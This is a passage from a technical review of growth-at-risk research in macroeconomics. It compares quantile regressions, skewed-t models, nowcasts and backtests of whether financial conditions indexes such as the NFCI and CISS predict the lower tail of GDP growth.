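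The three models had almost identical mean forecasts and root mean squared errors. The two models that used financial data had slightly better density scores. Plagborg-Møller and colleagues attribute this to the early release of financial data, which helps to estimate the global factor before the other series arrive. Business surveys come out almost as early, so financial data have little advantage. The models disagreed more about the variance, skewness and kurtosis. With the financial factor, kurtosis rose in 2008 and skewness jumped in early 2009, too late to serve as a warning.

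The early weeks of the pandemic were an unusual test because the economy changed faster than most monthly statistics could record. Plagborg-Møller and colleagues computed forecasts for the first two quarters of 2020 and the first quarter of 2021, using the data available on the first business days of February, March and April. The forecasts from the model with only nonfinancial data hardly changed. Those from the model with the global and financial factors shifted toward lower growth at the beginning of April, when the only data available for March were financial. Even so, the forecasts fell far short of the actual collapse. The official advance estimate of growth for the first quarter was −4.8%, and the second quarter was far worse.

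In late 2008 financial data had no such advantage, because by the time December's financial data arrived in January 2009, the model already had macroeconomic figures for October and November that showed output falling. The pandemic case may understate how early markets reacted, because the model received financial data only once a month. Credit spreads rose sharply by mid-March 2020, and a model with daily data could have responded about two weeks sooner. But this evidence is about the current quarter and doesn't show whether financial data can predict a slump a year ahead.

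### How precisely the moments can be estimated

Quantile regressions followed by a fitted distribution give no simple measure of how uncertain the variance or skewness is. Plagborg-Møller and colleagues therefore estimated the whole distribution in one step, on US data from 1975 to 2019:

yₜ₊₁ = μₜ + σₜεₜ₊₁, where ε has a skewed t-distribution with shape αₜ and ν degrees of freedom

The location μ, the logarithm of the scale σ and the shape α are each a linear function of current growth, the global factor and the financial factor, while the degrees of freedom are constant. Bayesian estimation produces thousands of plausible sets of coefficients, and each set implies a path for the mean, standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis. For each of these four moments, the 90% credible band in a given quarter contains the middle 90% of the values.

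The band for the mean is narrow compared with how far the mean moves over the business cycle, but the bands for the other moments are wide. The typical estimate of the standard deviation fluctuates, but it is most uncertain in the quarters where it may have moved most. The estimates for skewness are weaker still, and even the direction of the global and financial factors' effects is uncertain. Plagborg-Møller and colleagues estimate a 41% probability that a higher global factor raises the shape parameter by a meaningful amount and a 30% probability that it lowers it. For the financial factor, the probabilities are 13% and 29%.

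Plagborg-Møller and colleagues used the same model to compare the mean and the tail directly. If only the mean changes, expected shortfall stays the same distance below it. They found that expected shortfall varied a great deal, but its distance from the mean varied little. The probability of negative growth also varied widely because the mean moved, while the probability of growth below the mean stayed close to one half. Results for four quarters ahead were similar. They conclude that, for predicting recessions, the model does little more than a probit, a standard regression for yes-or-no outcomes.

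The four-quarter results come from a restrictive simulation. The model forecasts one quarter ahead, so the researchers simulated future factors from a linear model with normal shocks of constant variance and applied the one-quarter equation repeatedly. A four-quarter quantile regression could find a direct link between today's financial conditions and the spread of growth over the coming year, but this simulation would show that link only if it operated through the simulated factors and the one-quarter equation.

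### Bond spreads as the exception

Broad factors may obscure a useful individual series, so Plagborg-Møller and colleagues replaced the factors with 43 US predictors. They used a simpler model, in which growth is normally distributed and only its mean and variance change, and a horseshoe prior to pick out the strongest predictors.

The most important predictors of the mean were mainly real variables, such as inventories, employment and housing permits. Two financial variables also mattered: implied stock market volatility and the gap between the yields of AAA-rated corporate bonds and ten-year Treasury bonds. This bond spread was the only predictor of the variance with strong support. A one-standard-deviation change in the spread is associated with a roughly 10% to 30% change in the volatility of growth, although the estimates do not rule out an effect near zero. The direction of the effect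 is unclear because Plagborg-Møller and colleagues describe higher volatility when the spread widens but print a negative coefficient, which would mean lower volatility.

They could not check this result abroad, because their data for the other 12 countries contain no corporate bond spreads. The predictors they did have gave inconsistent results. The slope of the yield curve passed a lenient test as a predictor of volatility in seven of the 13 countries. Across countries, a one-standard-deviation rise in US stock market volatility tended to go with growth about 6% more volatile. Other financial variables had large effects in a few countries, sometimes with opposite signs. No variable predicted changes in skewness in more than a few countries. The average skew was negative in the US, Germany and France, for example, and positive in the UK, Italy and Australia.

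### What the wide bands leave open

A wide band around skewness does not show that skewness is constant, and the same is true of the spread. With normal errors and 176 quarters of data, the estimated effect of a standardised predictor on the logarithm of the spread has a standard error of about 1/√(2 × 176), or 0.05. An effect of 10% per standard deviation would therefore be only just detectable, and fat tails make detection harder, so the data can easily be consistent with both this effect and no effect. But an effect of this size would matter in a crisis. If financial stress rose by three standard deviations, the spread would widen by 35%. With an initial standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the 5% quantile would then fall by more than a point even if the mean stayed the same.

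The bands also combine uncertainty about the average level with uncertainty about changes over time. In the discussion published with the paper, Giovanni Ricco, one of its authors, noted that a flat line fits inside the band for the standard deviation. The changes could still be significant, because uncertainty about the average level widens the band in every quarter, even if the data give a precise estimate of the difference between a calm quarter and a crisis. This problem is visible for skewness. With data starting in 1975, the model cannot distinguish positive average skewness with a low location from negative average skewness with a high one. Plagborg-Møller and colleagues attribute the ambiguity to the erratic growth of 1975 to 1979, and when they drop those years the estimates point towards negative skewness. The coefficients for the factors' effects on skewness are uncertain, however,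 so the pessimistic reading is better supported for those effects.

In a comment published with the paper, Nellie Liang raised a different objection, that the global factor already contains financial data, so the financial factor captures only the movement the two don't share. If financial stress and falling output reinforce each other, much of the financial signal ends up in the global factor. Liang took a real activity index with no financial components, removed its influence from the NFCI, and ran quantile regressions for growth one quarter ahead. The NFCI slope was still significantly steeper at the 5% quantile than at the median. Liang concluded that financial conditions matter for the variance even after accounting for real activity, though this is an in-sample result with few observations from periods of tight financial conditions.

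Liang's objection weakens the claim that financial data add little, but it weakens the claim about the tails less. The third model contains both factors, so a shared signal about spread or skewness could still appear through the global factor, but Plagborg-Møller and colleagues found no reliable effect there either. Both factors may miss some signal, since two series cannot preserve all the information in more than 100. The nowcasts avoid the problem of shared movement because one of the models used no financial data. Its density scores were only slightly worse, though that comparison covers only the current quarter.

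Mark Gertler, another discussant, accepted the forecasting results but pointed out that finance can matter to the economy even if the forecasts are poor. His evidence on credit booms illustrates how a real risk factor can be a weak predictor, since crises are much more likely after a boom but most booms end without one. In international data, a financial crisis followed two years of above-average credit growth 4.9% of the time, compared with 2.8% otherwise.

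### Skewness that moves with the business cycle

Delle Monache, De Polis and Petrella, in *Modeling and Forecasting Macroeconomic Downside Risk*, reach a more optimistic conclusion with a different model. They first fitted US growth with two lags and skewed t errors, and tested whether letting the distribution's shape parameter change over time would improve the fit. They rejected a constant shape at the 1% level, even after allowing the location and scale to vary.

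In their full model, a shape parameter ρ between −1 and 1 controls the skew, and negative values put more probability to the left of the most likely growth rate. After a transformation that keeps ρ inside its limits, the shape is the sum of a slow trend d and a temporary component c:

dₜ₊₁ = dₜ + a·sₜ

cₜ₊₁ = φcₜ + b′xₜ + k·sₜ

The term x contains the risk, credit, leverage and nonfinancial leverage components of the NFCI. The term s is the score, which measures how the shape should have differed to make the latest growth figure more likely. A surprisingly bad quarter makes s negative and tilts the next forecast to the left. The location and scale have similar equations. The model limits the influence of extreme quarters such as those of 2020. In the model of Plagborg-Møller and co-authors, by contrast, the distribution changes only when the predictors change, so past forecast errors do not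 affect it.

Delle Monache and colleagues found negative skewness before and during recessions and positive skewness in expansions. Nonfinancial leverage, which includes household debt, accounts for most of the temporary movement in the distribution's shape that is due to financial data, while the risk component matters more for the spread. Trend skewness began to fall in the late 1980s and became negative after the financial crisis. They argue that the decline in US volatility since the mid-1980s came almost entirely from smaller upside surprises.

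These results are consistent with finding no significant skewness in pooled GDP growth data. Delle Monache and colleagues simulated 10,000 histories from their model and could not find significant skewness in the pooled data, because left-skewed recessions and right-skewed expansions partly offset each other. In other simulations, where the true distribution was always symmetric, they estimated almost no skewness with the model, even though the mean and the spread were linked.

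The two papers' descriptions of the data differ less than their conclusions suggest, because a change in shape also changes the mean. In the model of Delle Monache and colleagues, the location is the most likely growth rate. It hardly moves over the cycle, and most of the fall in mean growth in recessions comes from a change in shape. A researcher who allowed only the mean to move would describe much of the same fall as a shift in location. The table uses Delle Monache and colleagues' distribution with normal tails to show how similar the two descriptions can be.

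| Forecast | Mean | Standard deviation | 5% quantile | 95% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, location 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 | −0.8 | 5.8 |
| Same location, tilted left (ρ = −0.5) | 0.9 | 2.1 | −3.0 | 3.8 |
| Normal, same mean and spread as the tilted forecast | 0.9 | 2.1 | −2.6 | 4.4 |

The tilt lowers the 5% quantile by 2.2 points, and a normal forecast with the right mean and spread captures about four fifths of that drop. Skewness accounts for the remaining 0.4 points, a difference that is very hard to detect in a few dozen recession quarters.

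### Forecast gains from changing skewness

Delle Monache and colleagues tested their model on forecasts from 1980 to 2020, with real-time vintages of GDP but the latest version of the NFCI. The benchmark was an autoregression with normal GARCH errors. Each value in the table is the model's loss divided by the benchmark's, so a value below 1 is an improvement.

| Measure | One quarter: no financial data | One quarter: four NFCI components | One year: no financial data | One year: four NFCI components |
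|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.842 | 0.812 | 0.720 | 0.694 |
| Score weighted towards the left tail | 0.960 | 0.926 | 0.778 | 0.766 |
| Tick loss, low quantile | 0.978 | 0.900 | 0.692 | 0.622 |
| Joint loss, quantile and expected shortfall | 0.831 | 0.819 | 0.241 | 0.310 |

All the improvements are significant at the 10% level except the tick loss at one quarter without financial data. These are large gains over a type of model that is usually hard to beat, but the mean forecast improved too (first row). At one quarter, a 19% lower mean squared error means that errors were about 10% smaller. If every loss shrank in proportion, that alone would explain the improvement in the left-tail score and the tick loss. At one year, errors were about 17% smaller, while those two measures fell by 23% and 38%, so a better mean forecast probably doesn't explain all of the improvement. The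 calculation is rough because a few extreme quarters strongly influence squared errors.

The effect of the financial data is easier to isolate, since the model is otherwise the same. Adding the NFCI components reduced the mean forecast's errors by about 2% at both horizons, but lowered the tick loss by 8% at one quarter and 10% at one year. This suggests that the components help with the lower tail in particular. The other measures give less support, since at one year the left-tail score barely improved and the joint loss for the quantile and the expected shortfall got worse. The published tests compare each version with the benchmark, not with the other version.

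The closest test of changing skewness is a robustness check in which Delle Monache and colleagues found that the gains come from variation in the asymmetry, not from a constant asymmetry. They also report that the results hold without 2020. Their model's advantage in the tail is much smaller against the quantile method of *Vulnerable Growth*. Over the full period, its left-tail scores were 1% worse at one quarter and 3% worse at one year, with neither difference significant. From 2000 onwards, they were 6% better at both horizons, but significantly so only at one quarter. A model of changing skewness can therefore clearly beat a normal GARCH model without forecasting the lower tail more accurately than a simple quantile regression.

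### Testing for equal slopes

Lin and Song take a more direct approach and test whether the NFCI has the same slope at every quantile, as it would if it only shifted the distribution. They impose a candidate slope at all quantiles, re-estimate the other coefficients, and record when growth falls below each fitted quantile. If the slope is right, the NFCI and current growth should not help predict these breaches. They search over many weightings of the two predictors for one under which breaches are too common or too rare, and combine the evidence from all quantiles.

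Lin and Song rejected the OLS slope as a common slope only in the four-quarter lower tail, and they also tested a range of other common slopes. Between the 10% and 90% quantiles, some negative common slopes were not rejected at either horizon. The steeper estimates in the lower tail therefore do not rule out a location shift over that range. At four quarters, the slopes that were not rejected formed several separate groups instead of one interval, which makes them hard to interpret.

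The four-quarter rejection in the lower tail is fairly robust, since it holds for every block length that Lin and Song used to account for overlapping outcomes. Their evidence that the NFCI slope differs from zero over the wider range is more fragile, with a p-value of 0.07 in the main test, 0.11 with shorter blocks and 0.18 before 2020. The four-quarter results also call for caution because the test goes beyond the conditions under which they prove that the method works. It uses the quarterly average of the NFCI, whereas the one-quarter test uses the last weekly value, so the different results may reflect how they measured the NFCI as well as the horizon. Failures to reject are also weak evidence, because they simulated the test's power with 500 and 1,000 observations, and the GDP samples have fewer than 220.

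Lange, van Os and van Dijk (2026), in *Implicit score-driven filters for time-varying parameter models*, compared common and separate slopes in a model of the 5%, 10%, 25% and 50% quantiles of US growth from 1971 to 2021. After each new growth figure, every quantile moves towards it, but never past it. The forecast for the next quarter is then

Qₜ₊₁(τ) = (1 − Φ)·c(τ) + Φ·Q*ₜ(τ) + γ·NFCIₜ

where Q* is the updated quantile and c(τ) is its long-run level. The slope γ is the same for all four quantiles and its estimate is negative. Lange and colleagues found that separate slopes improved the fit too little to justify the extra parameters.

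This is only limited evidence for a common slope. The comparison is in sample and leaves out the upper quantiles, where the slopes in *Vulnerable Growth* differ most from those in the lower tail. A common slope also has a practical advantage in this model, because it keeps the quantiles from crossing. The spread can also change independently of the NFCI. With the estimated learning rate of 4.0, a severe fall in growth lowers the 5% quantile by up to 3.8 points and the median by up to 2.0. Separate NFCI slopes therefore had to improve on a model that already widens the lower tail after a very bad quarter, much as GARCH does.

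### Detecting errors in expected shortfall forecasts

*Backtesting High-Dimensional Expected Shortfall* uses 64 candidate predictors for the G7 economies to test whether financial and macroeconomic data could have predicted the errors of an expected shortfall model that uses only past growth.

Expected shortfall is hard to test because nobody observes it, even afterwards. The backtest replaces growth Y with an adjusted outcome whose average equals the expected shortfall when the quantile q is right:

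Y* = q + (1/π)·1{Y ≤ q}·(Y − q)

With a tail probability π of 5% and a quantile of −2, the adjusted outcome is −2 in every quarter where growth stays above the quantile. If growth is −5, the adjusted outcome is −2 + 20 × (−3) = −62. The few quarters in the tail therefore account for almost all the variation in the adjusted outcome.

The test subtracts the shortfall forecast from Y* and multiplies the difference by a variable that might reveal an error, such as a measure of financial stress. If the forecast is right, the average product should be close to zero. Before multiplying, the researcher removes the part of that variable that the model's predictors can explain. Without this step, small errors in estimating a large model can look like a failure of the model itself. Simulations in the paper show that conventional tests can reject correct forecasts far too often for this reason.

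For the US, the backtest rejected the growth-only model when tested with some financial variables, even after a correction for multiple testing. But a penalised regression used to choose predictors for the shortfall forecast added none. These results are compatible because the penalty drops predictors whose effects are too small or too uncertain to be worth estimating, while the backtest checks only whether the omitted effect is zero. For Canada, allowing for estimation error turned some rejections into acceptances and vice versa, depending on the variable used in the test.

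If the underlying quantile model is right, the US rejection is evidence that financial data contain information about expected shortfall that past growth does not. It does not show that this information is specific to the tail, because a growth-only model would also fail if financial conditions moved only the mean. Testing for tail-specific information would require backtesting a shortfall forecast built around a mean forecast that already uses the financial data.

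## Nowcasts and one-quarter-ahead forecasts in real time

Most of the tests so far gave each model a complete set of quarterly data. But midway through a quarter, a forecaster has share prices up to yesterday, employment up to last month, and GDP for a quarter that ended weeks or months ago. A tail forecast for the current quarter depends on how the model handles these gaps and on whether its inputs existed on the day of the forecast.

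### What a forecaster knows each week

Carriero, Clark and Marcellino (2022), in *Nowcasting Tail Risk to Economic Activity at a Weekly Frequency*, make 15 weekly forecasts for each quarter. The first comes at the end of the quarter's first full week, and the last just before the first estimate of that quarter's GDP. The table shows the latest US data available on four of those dates.

| End of week | GDP | Employment | Retail sales | Industrial production | Share prices |
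|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two quarters back | Last month of previous quarter | Second month of previous quarter | Second month of previous quarter | Week 1 |
| 5 | Previous quarter | Month 1 | Last month of previous quarter | Last month of previous quarter | Week 5 |
| 9 | Previous quarter | Month 2 | Month 1 | Month 1 | Week 9 |
| 15 | Previous quarter | Month 3 | Month 3 | Month 3 | Week 15 |

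Carriero and colleagues deal with the gaps by running a separate regression for each of the 15 weeks. They split every monthly series into three quarterly ones, one for each month of the quarter. In week 9, for example, the regression includes two months of employment growth but only one of retail sales. They don't have to fill in missing values, but the largest regression has 47 predictors, so they shrink the coefficients with Bayesian priors.

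MIDAS quantile regression, which *Words Matter* applies to company reports, keeps every daily or weekly value and restricts the weights instead. Ferrara, Mogliani and Sahuc (2021), in *High-Frequency Monitoring of Growth-at-Risk*, use the last 60 daily values of a financial index x. The index enters the quantile equation, alongside past growth and a business survey, as

Σ B(c)·x(d − c), with B(c) = θ₀ + θ₁c + θ₂c² + θ₃c³ and c = 0, 1, …, 59

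where d is today. The weights must fall smoothly to zero at the oldest day, which leaves only two free coefficients for 60 values. In the simplest such curve, B(c) is proportional to (59 − c)², and today's value counts about four times as much as the value 30 trading days ago.

The method estimates separate weights for each quantile, so it still has few observations from which to estimate the weights for the tails. *MIDAS-QR with 2-Dimensional Structure* (2024) reports improvements from linking the weights across quantiles. An early version of Carriero and colleagues' *Nowcasting Tail Risks to Economic Activity with Many Indicators* found that ordinary and MIDAS quantile regressions fitted very well in sample, but their forecasts were clearly worse than those of Bayesian models.

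### Rebuilding the NFCI week by week

Amburgey and McCracken rebuilt the NFCI for each week from 1988 to 2011, using the component series that already had two years of data. They followed the original release dates and used old vintages of GDP. They ran software from the index's creators to estimate a dynamic factor model, in which a single unobserved weekly factor drives all the series and depends on its own 15 previous values. One estimation could take more than five hours, so they re-estimated the parameters once a month and updated only the data in other weeks.

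The rebuilt vintages resemble the official ones. Those from 2002 to 2010 have correlations of at least 0.97 with every official vintage examined, and even the vintages of January 1988 and January 2020 have a correlation of 0.93. The largest differences are in the newest weeks of each vintage, which are the weeks a forecaster relies on most.

Revisions to the underlying data explain little of these differences. The results hardly changed when Amburgey and McCracken re-estimated several old vintages with revised data, so look-ahead bias from the GDP figures in the index is probably small.

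### A test for nested models and revised data

Amburgey and McCracken compare a quantile regression that uses only the latest published growth rate with one that also uses the NFCI. The first model is nested in the second, so the usual test is invalid if the NFCI adds no predictive information.

Data revisions can solve this problem. With unrevised data, the true coefficients minimise expected tick loss, so small errors in estimating them barely matter. But a forecaster estimates the coefficients mostly on revised data and then applies them to first releases. If first releases are systematically too low or too high, growth no longer falls below the forecast with probability τ. The slope of the expected loss at that point is then not zero, and estimation errors change the loss roughly in proportion to their size. These errors are approximately normal in large samples, so the average loss difference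 is too. The test statistic for P forecasts is

t = √P · d̄ / √Ω, with Ω = λ·D·V·D′

Here d̄ is the average difference in tick loss, D is the slope of the expected loss with respect to the coefficients, V is the sampling variance of the coefficients, and λ depends on the relative lengths of the evaluation and estimation samples. If revisions had no such effect, D would be zero and the test would not work.

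In simulations where the predictor had no forecasting value, the new test wrongly rejected equal accuracy in 3% to 14% of samples, compared with a nominal rate of 5%. A test with the usual standard error wrongly rejected it in up to half of the samples.

In another set of simulations, the predictor was useful but moved only the mean. With 100 quarters in the first estimation sample and random revisions, the test detected a difference at the 5% quantile in 22% to 33% of samples, and at the median in 44% to 86%. So if the NFCI only shifted the location of the growth distribution, its value should be easier to detect at the median than in the tail.

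### Gains from adding the NFCI

The forecasts are made on the first day of the second month of each quarter. On 1 May 1988, for example, the one-quarter forecast is for the second quarter of 1988, which began a month earlier, so it is a nowcast. The four-quarter forecast covers the current quarter and the next three.

The table shows how adding the NFCI changes average tick loss over the evaluation period, 1988 to 2019. The first estimation sample has 60 quarters, and each later sample adds one more. An asterisk marks significance at the 5% level.

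| Quantile | One quarter, final index | One quarter, real-time index | Four quarters, final index | Four quarters, real-time index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −48%* | −46%* | −33% | −47%* |
| 10% | −41%* | −36%* | −29% | −45%* |
| 50% | +7% | +10% | +11% | +9% |
| 90% | +3% | +3% | +3% | +8% |
| 95% | +2% | +3% | +6% | +5% |

The NFCI nearly halves the loss at the 5% quantile but does not reduce it at the median, the opposite of what the simulations suggest for a pure location shift. Using the final index instead of the real-time one made the one-quarter results look slightly better and the four-quarter results look worse. The lower-tail gains are smaller when the first sample has only 30 quarters. With rolling windows of 30 quarters, the real-time index more than doubles the four-quarter loss at the 95% quantile, a sign of how noisy regressions on such short samples are.

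These are some of the strongest real-time results in favour of the NFCI, but the benchmark is a quantile autoregression rather than a mean forecast that draws on many indicators. It ignores the employment reports and business surveys that a forecaster would have on 1 May. Its only predictor, past growth, contributes little. Across 60 model variants, including past growth lowered the loss at the 5% quantile by about 5% on average, while including the NFCI lowered it by around 40%.

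The benchmark also cannot track changes in volatility. The estimation data start in 1973, and US growth became much steadier in the mid-1980s. A quantile autoregression estimated on data that include the 1970s will therefore keep its 5% quantile too low in the 1990s. The NFCI was much higher during the 1970s and early 1980s, so a model that includes it can associate the earlier slumps with tight financial conditions and raise the quantile when conditions are loose. Consistent with this, the accumulated gain grows through most of the period, not just in recessions. A GARCH band would also have narrowed as forecast errors became smaller, but Amburgey and McCracken did not test one.

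### A stronger signal before recessions

The real-time index has its clearest advantage in forecasts whose horizon includes a recession. In one-quarter-ahead forecasts of this kind, the model with the real-time index had about 30% lower loss at the 5% quantile than both the autoregression and the model with the final index. It beat the autoregression up to roughly a year ahead, while the model with the final index did worse than the autoregression at every horizon from one to 12 quarters.

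Amburgey and McCracken attribute the difference to smoothing. The final index estimates each past value using data from before and after that date, which can flatten a rise in stress just before a recession. A vintage published just before a recession contains no later data, so the rise remains visible. With an NFCI slope of −2.5, using the vintage instead of the final index for early June 2000, nine months before a recession began, would lower a 5% quantile by 1.4 points.

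The way the forecasts are built may add to this effect. Each regression estimates the slope mostly from the smoothed history in that week's vintage, but the forecast multiplies that slope by the newest value, which has not been smoothed. The forecast therefore reacts more strongly than it would if the newest value were smoothed too.

Amburgey and McCracken found a similar ranking when they predicted recessions directly with a probit. The real-time index had some predictive value up to nearly two years ahead, compared with about one year for the final index. But there were only three US recessions between 1988 and 2019, and the first accounts for much of the final index's poor record. When forecasts made before 1992 were excluded, the final index also beat the autoregression at one, two and four quarters.

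### Weekly nowcasts with the same data for both methods

Carriero and colleagues' weekly study comes closer to a fair test because its mean-based and quantile models use the same predictors. The macroeconomic set contains employment, industrial production, retail sales, housing starts, a survey of manufacturers and unemployment insurance claims. The financial set adds the NFCI, share prices, the slope of the yield curve and a corporate bond spread.

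The mean-based model is a linear regression with stochastic volatility, and the alternative is a Bayesian quantile regression. The table gives tick loss at the 10% quantile from 1985 to 2019, relative to an autoregression with stochastic volatility. The average in the last row also includes a partial quantile regression.

| Model and data | Week 1 | Week 5 | Week 9 | Week 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
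| Mean-based, macroeconomic | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Quantile, macroeconomic | 1.08 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Mean-based, both sets | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Quantile, both sets | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Average forecast, both sets | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

The two methods are about equally accurate with both sets of predictors. The mean-based model is clearly better with only macroeconomic data, but this advantage disappears in forecasts from 2000 onwards.

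Financial data lower the mean-based model's loss by about 14% in week 1 but by only 1% in week 15. For the quantile regression, the reduction is still about 14% in week 15. One explanation is that late in the quarter the financial data mainly provide information about the spread of growth, which the mean-based model already estimates from its past errors. Schick's survey-based nowcasts suggested the same.

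The quantile regression did somewhat better than the mean-based model from 2007 to 2019. With both data sets, its loss was 11% lower in week 3 and slightly lower in most other weeks. But only about five of those 52 quarters should fall below a correct 10% quantile. The joint score for the quantile and expected shortfall also favoured neither method consistently. Carriero and colleagues tested each model against the autoregression but did not test the two against each other. They used real-time vintages for employment, production, retail sales and housing, but the final version of the NFCI.

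More data also made the forecast distributions more symmetric. With the NFCI as the only predictor, in-sample nowcasts in the first weeks of a quarter had a volatile lower tail and a stable upper one. This contrast weakened later in the quarter and weakened further when the other indicators were added, because the upper quantile then fell in recessions too. In the mean-based model, the 10% and 90% quantiles moved largely together. Part of the asymmetry in NFCI-only models may therefore come from leaving out information about the mean.

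Weekly data on steel, electricity, rail freight and fuel sales did not improve the nowcasts, and monthly statistics mattered more. Furno and Giannone (2024), in *Nowcasting Recession Risk*, argue that financial conditions still help to distinguish a downturn from an expansion in real time. Their monthly US and euro-area nowcasts are available on the first business day after the month ends.

### Daily monitoring in the euro area

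Ferrara and colleagues update their estimate of the 10% quantile of euro-area growth every day. They run one MIDAS quantile regression with the European Central Bank's index of systemic stress (CISS) and another with a financial conditions index from the Banque de France, then give more weight to the one with better recent scores in the left tail. Both regressions include a monthly survey of purchasing managers.

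They also estimated an ordinary MIDAS regression for the mean with the same data. The table compares the two versions from mid-2010 to 2019. Each value is a loss relative to a simple autoregression.

| Business days before quarter's end | 10% quantile: quantile version | 10% quantile: mean-based version | CRPS: quantile version | CRPS: mean-based version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
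| 20 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 40 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 1.05 | 1.13 |
| 60 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 1.03 | 1.10 |

Both versions greatly improve on the autoregression late in the quarter. At the 10% quantile, the two are nearly tied by then, and the mean-based version is slightly ahead earlier in the quarter. The quantile version does better on the CRPS, which covers the whole distribution, so its advantage is not in the lower tail, where growth-at-risk models are supposed to be most useful. The sample contains only 38 quarters, so only about four outcomes should fall below a correct 10% quantile.

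The daily measure would have been informative in 2011. It stayed between 0 and −0.5% (at a quarterly rate) in the first half of the year, began to fall quickly on 1 July, and reached −1.2% in the fourth quarter, when the recession began. It also tended to rise around four announcements of unconventional monetary policy between 2013 and 2016. Since the measure is calculated partly from asset prices, these rises may show only that markets welcomed the announcements.

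Market prices can also fail to reflect a risk. The forecast distribution for early 2020 hardly changed between 24 January and 26 February, and the daily measure first fell significantly on 11 March. ESM (2026), a publication of the euro area's rescue fund, cautions that asset prices and stress measures may not fully reflect risks such as policy uncertainty.

### A strong link that was hard to use in Italy

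In *Financial conditions and growth at risk in Italy*, Alessandri, Del Vecchio and Miglietta (2019) first found a familiar pattern over the full sample, in which a tighter financial conditions index went with much lower growth at the 10% quantile over the following year and almost no change at the 90% quantile. They then tested 15 financial indicators out of sample, from 2006 to 2018.

The table gives the gain in tick loss for GDP relative to two benchmarks, averaged over the 5%, 10% and 20% quantiles. The benchmarks are the historical quantile and a quantile regression on current growth.

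| Indicator | 3 months, against historical quantile | 3 months, against growth only | 12 months, against historical quantile | 12 months, against growth only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of Italy financial conditions index | 40% | 11% | 26% | 23% |
| Euro-area stress index (CISS) | 42% | 14% | 32% | 35% |
| US implied stock volatility (VIX) | 35% | 13% | 13% | 9% |
| Sovereign stress index | 20% | −13% | 8% | 11% |
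| Slope of the yield curve | 11% | −12% | −12% | −17% |

Three months ahead, most of the apparent gain comes from current growth. For a monthly indicator of the Italian economy, Alessandri and colleagues estimate that the coefficient on its own recent value is about 0.4 at the median but close to 1 or higher in the lowest quantiles. A weak month therefore lowers the bottom of the distribution much more than the middle, even without financial data. The gains from the CISS and the Bank of Italy index persist twelve months ahead, but current growth is a poor predictor of growth over the coming year, so the second benchmark is only slightly harder to beat than the first.

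The quantile forecasts also gave false alarms and were often too low. In the financial crisis, the median forecast for annual growth fell to about −12%, compared with an actual low of −8.5%. The one-year probability of a contraction averaged 40% over the period and often jumped by 10 percentage points or more in one quarter, then fell back in the next. The Bank of Italy index begins in December 1998, so the first regressions had fewer than 30 quarters of data, in which only one or two outcomes would be expected to fall below a 5% quantile.

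The best indicator changed from one crisis to the next. The CISS rose early in 2008 and captured the global crisis well, while the Bank of Italy index was better at detecting the sovereign debt crisis of 2011–12. Combining them did not systematically improve the forecasts, because their largest errors tended to coincide. In *Daily growth at risk*, Chuliá, Garrón and Uribe (2024) also found that the relative forecasting value of financial and real indicators for the US changes over time. Alessandri and colleagues conclude that the estimates are not reliable enough to use directly in decisions on bank regulation.

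### How the quarters of 2020 affect estimates and scores

US GDP growth was −37.7% in the second quarter of 2020 and +28.8% in the third, measured as 400 times the quarterly log change. In Carriero and colleagues' study, the autoregression's average tick loss at the 10% quantile was about 0.36 before 2020 and about 11 in 2020. The four quarters of 2020 produced almost as much total loss as the previous 140, so an average that included them would be a poor measure of forecast accuracy in ordinary recessions.

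Quantile regression resists extreme outcomes but not extreme predictors. Each quarter pulls on a slope in proportion to

x·(τ − 1{y<q})

where x is the predictor's distance from its average and q is the fitted quantile, so the size of the outcome y does not matter. But the collapse in the second quarter became the predictor for the third, about 40 points below average growth, when a typical quarter is perhaps 2 points away. At the 95% quantile, the rebound pulls on the growth slope with a force of 0.95 × 40 = 38, twenty times that of an ordinary quarter above the line. At the 5% quantile its force is only 0.05 × 40 = 2, about the same as one ordinary breach. The rebound therefore distorts the upper quantiles far more than growth-at-risk.

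Models with stochastic volatility have a different problem. They treat a rise in volatility as persistent. In Carriero and colleagues' standard version, the estimated standard deviation for late 2020 was four to five times its level two years earlier. If the mean forecast is 4 and the standard deviation rises from 2 to 9, the 10% quantile drops from 1.4 to −7.5. Carriero and colleagues therefore added an outlier term that can widen the error band for one quarter without affecting the next.

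Amburgey and McCracken left 2020 and 2021 out of their formal tests. This favours the NFCI, because both versions of the index did worse than the autoregression at the 5% quantile during the pandemic. The pandemic did not begin as a financial crisis, so it may be weak evidence of how the NFCI performs in one, but a central bank that had relied on the index would still have had less accurate tail forecasts.

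Carriero and colleagues instead scored 2020 separately. With macroeconomic and financial data, the mean-based model's loss at the 10% quantile was 22% of the autoregression's by week 11, and the quantile regression's was 20%. Most first-quarter nowcasts turned sharply negative only in week 12, about four weeks after share prices began to fall. For the second quarter, the final 10% quantile forecasts were close to the actual collapse in GDP. For the third, neither the central nor the tail forecasts captured the size of the rebound.

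## Forecasts one year ahead and beyond

Most of the indicators that improve a nowcast carry little information about growth two years later. In the earlier GARCH example, each quarter's growth depends on the previous quarter's with a coefficient of 0.3. The latest growth rate then explains 9% of the variance of growth next quarter, 3% of the variance of average growth over the next four quarters, and less than 1% over the next twelve. A mean forecast based on it therefore soon settles near the long-run average. The spread of outcomes around the forecast can be more persistent. In the example, a tenth of any remaining increase in the error variance fades each quarter, so about half of the increase is left after seven quarters.

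Slow-moving variables such as credit growth and leverage might help forecast the tail for a different reason. Heavy borrowing can make a slump worse even if it doesn't cause it. When asset prices fall, indebted households and firms cut their spending, and lenders with losses cut credit. Suppose the probability of a crisis is 4.9% after rapid credit growth and 2.8% otherwise, as in Gertler's data. Suppose also that annual growth in years without a crisis is normally distributed with a mean of 2.5% and a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and that a crisis lowers the mean by 6 points. The higher crisis risk then lowers mean growth by only 0.13 points, but it lowers the 5% quantile by 0.9 points, from −0.5% to −1.4%. A normal forecast with the correct mean and standard deviation would capture only about half of that fall.

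### Pooling countries and projecting directly

A single country has too few crises to estimate such an effect, so researchers pool several countries in a panel quantile regression. For growth in country i over the next h quarters, the τ-quantile is

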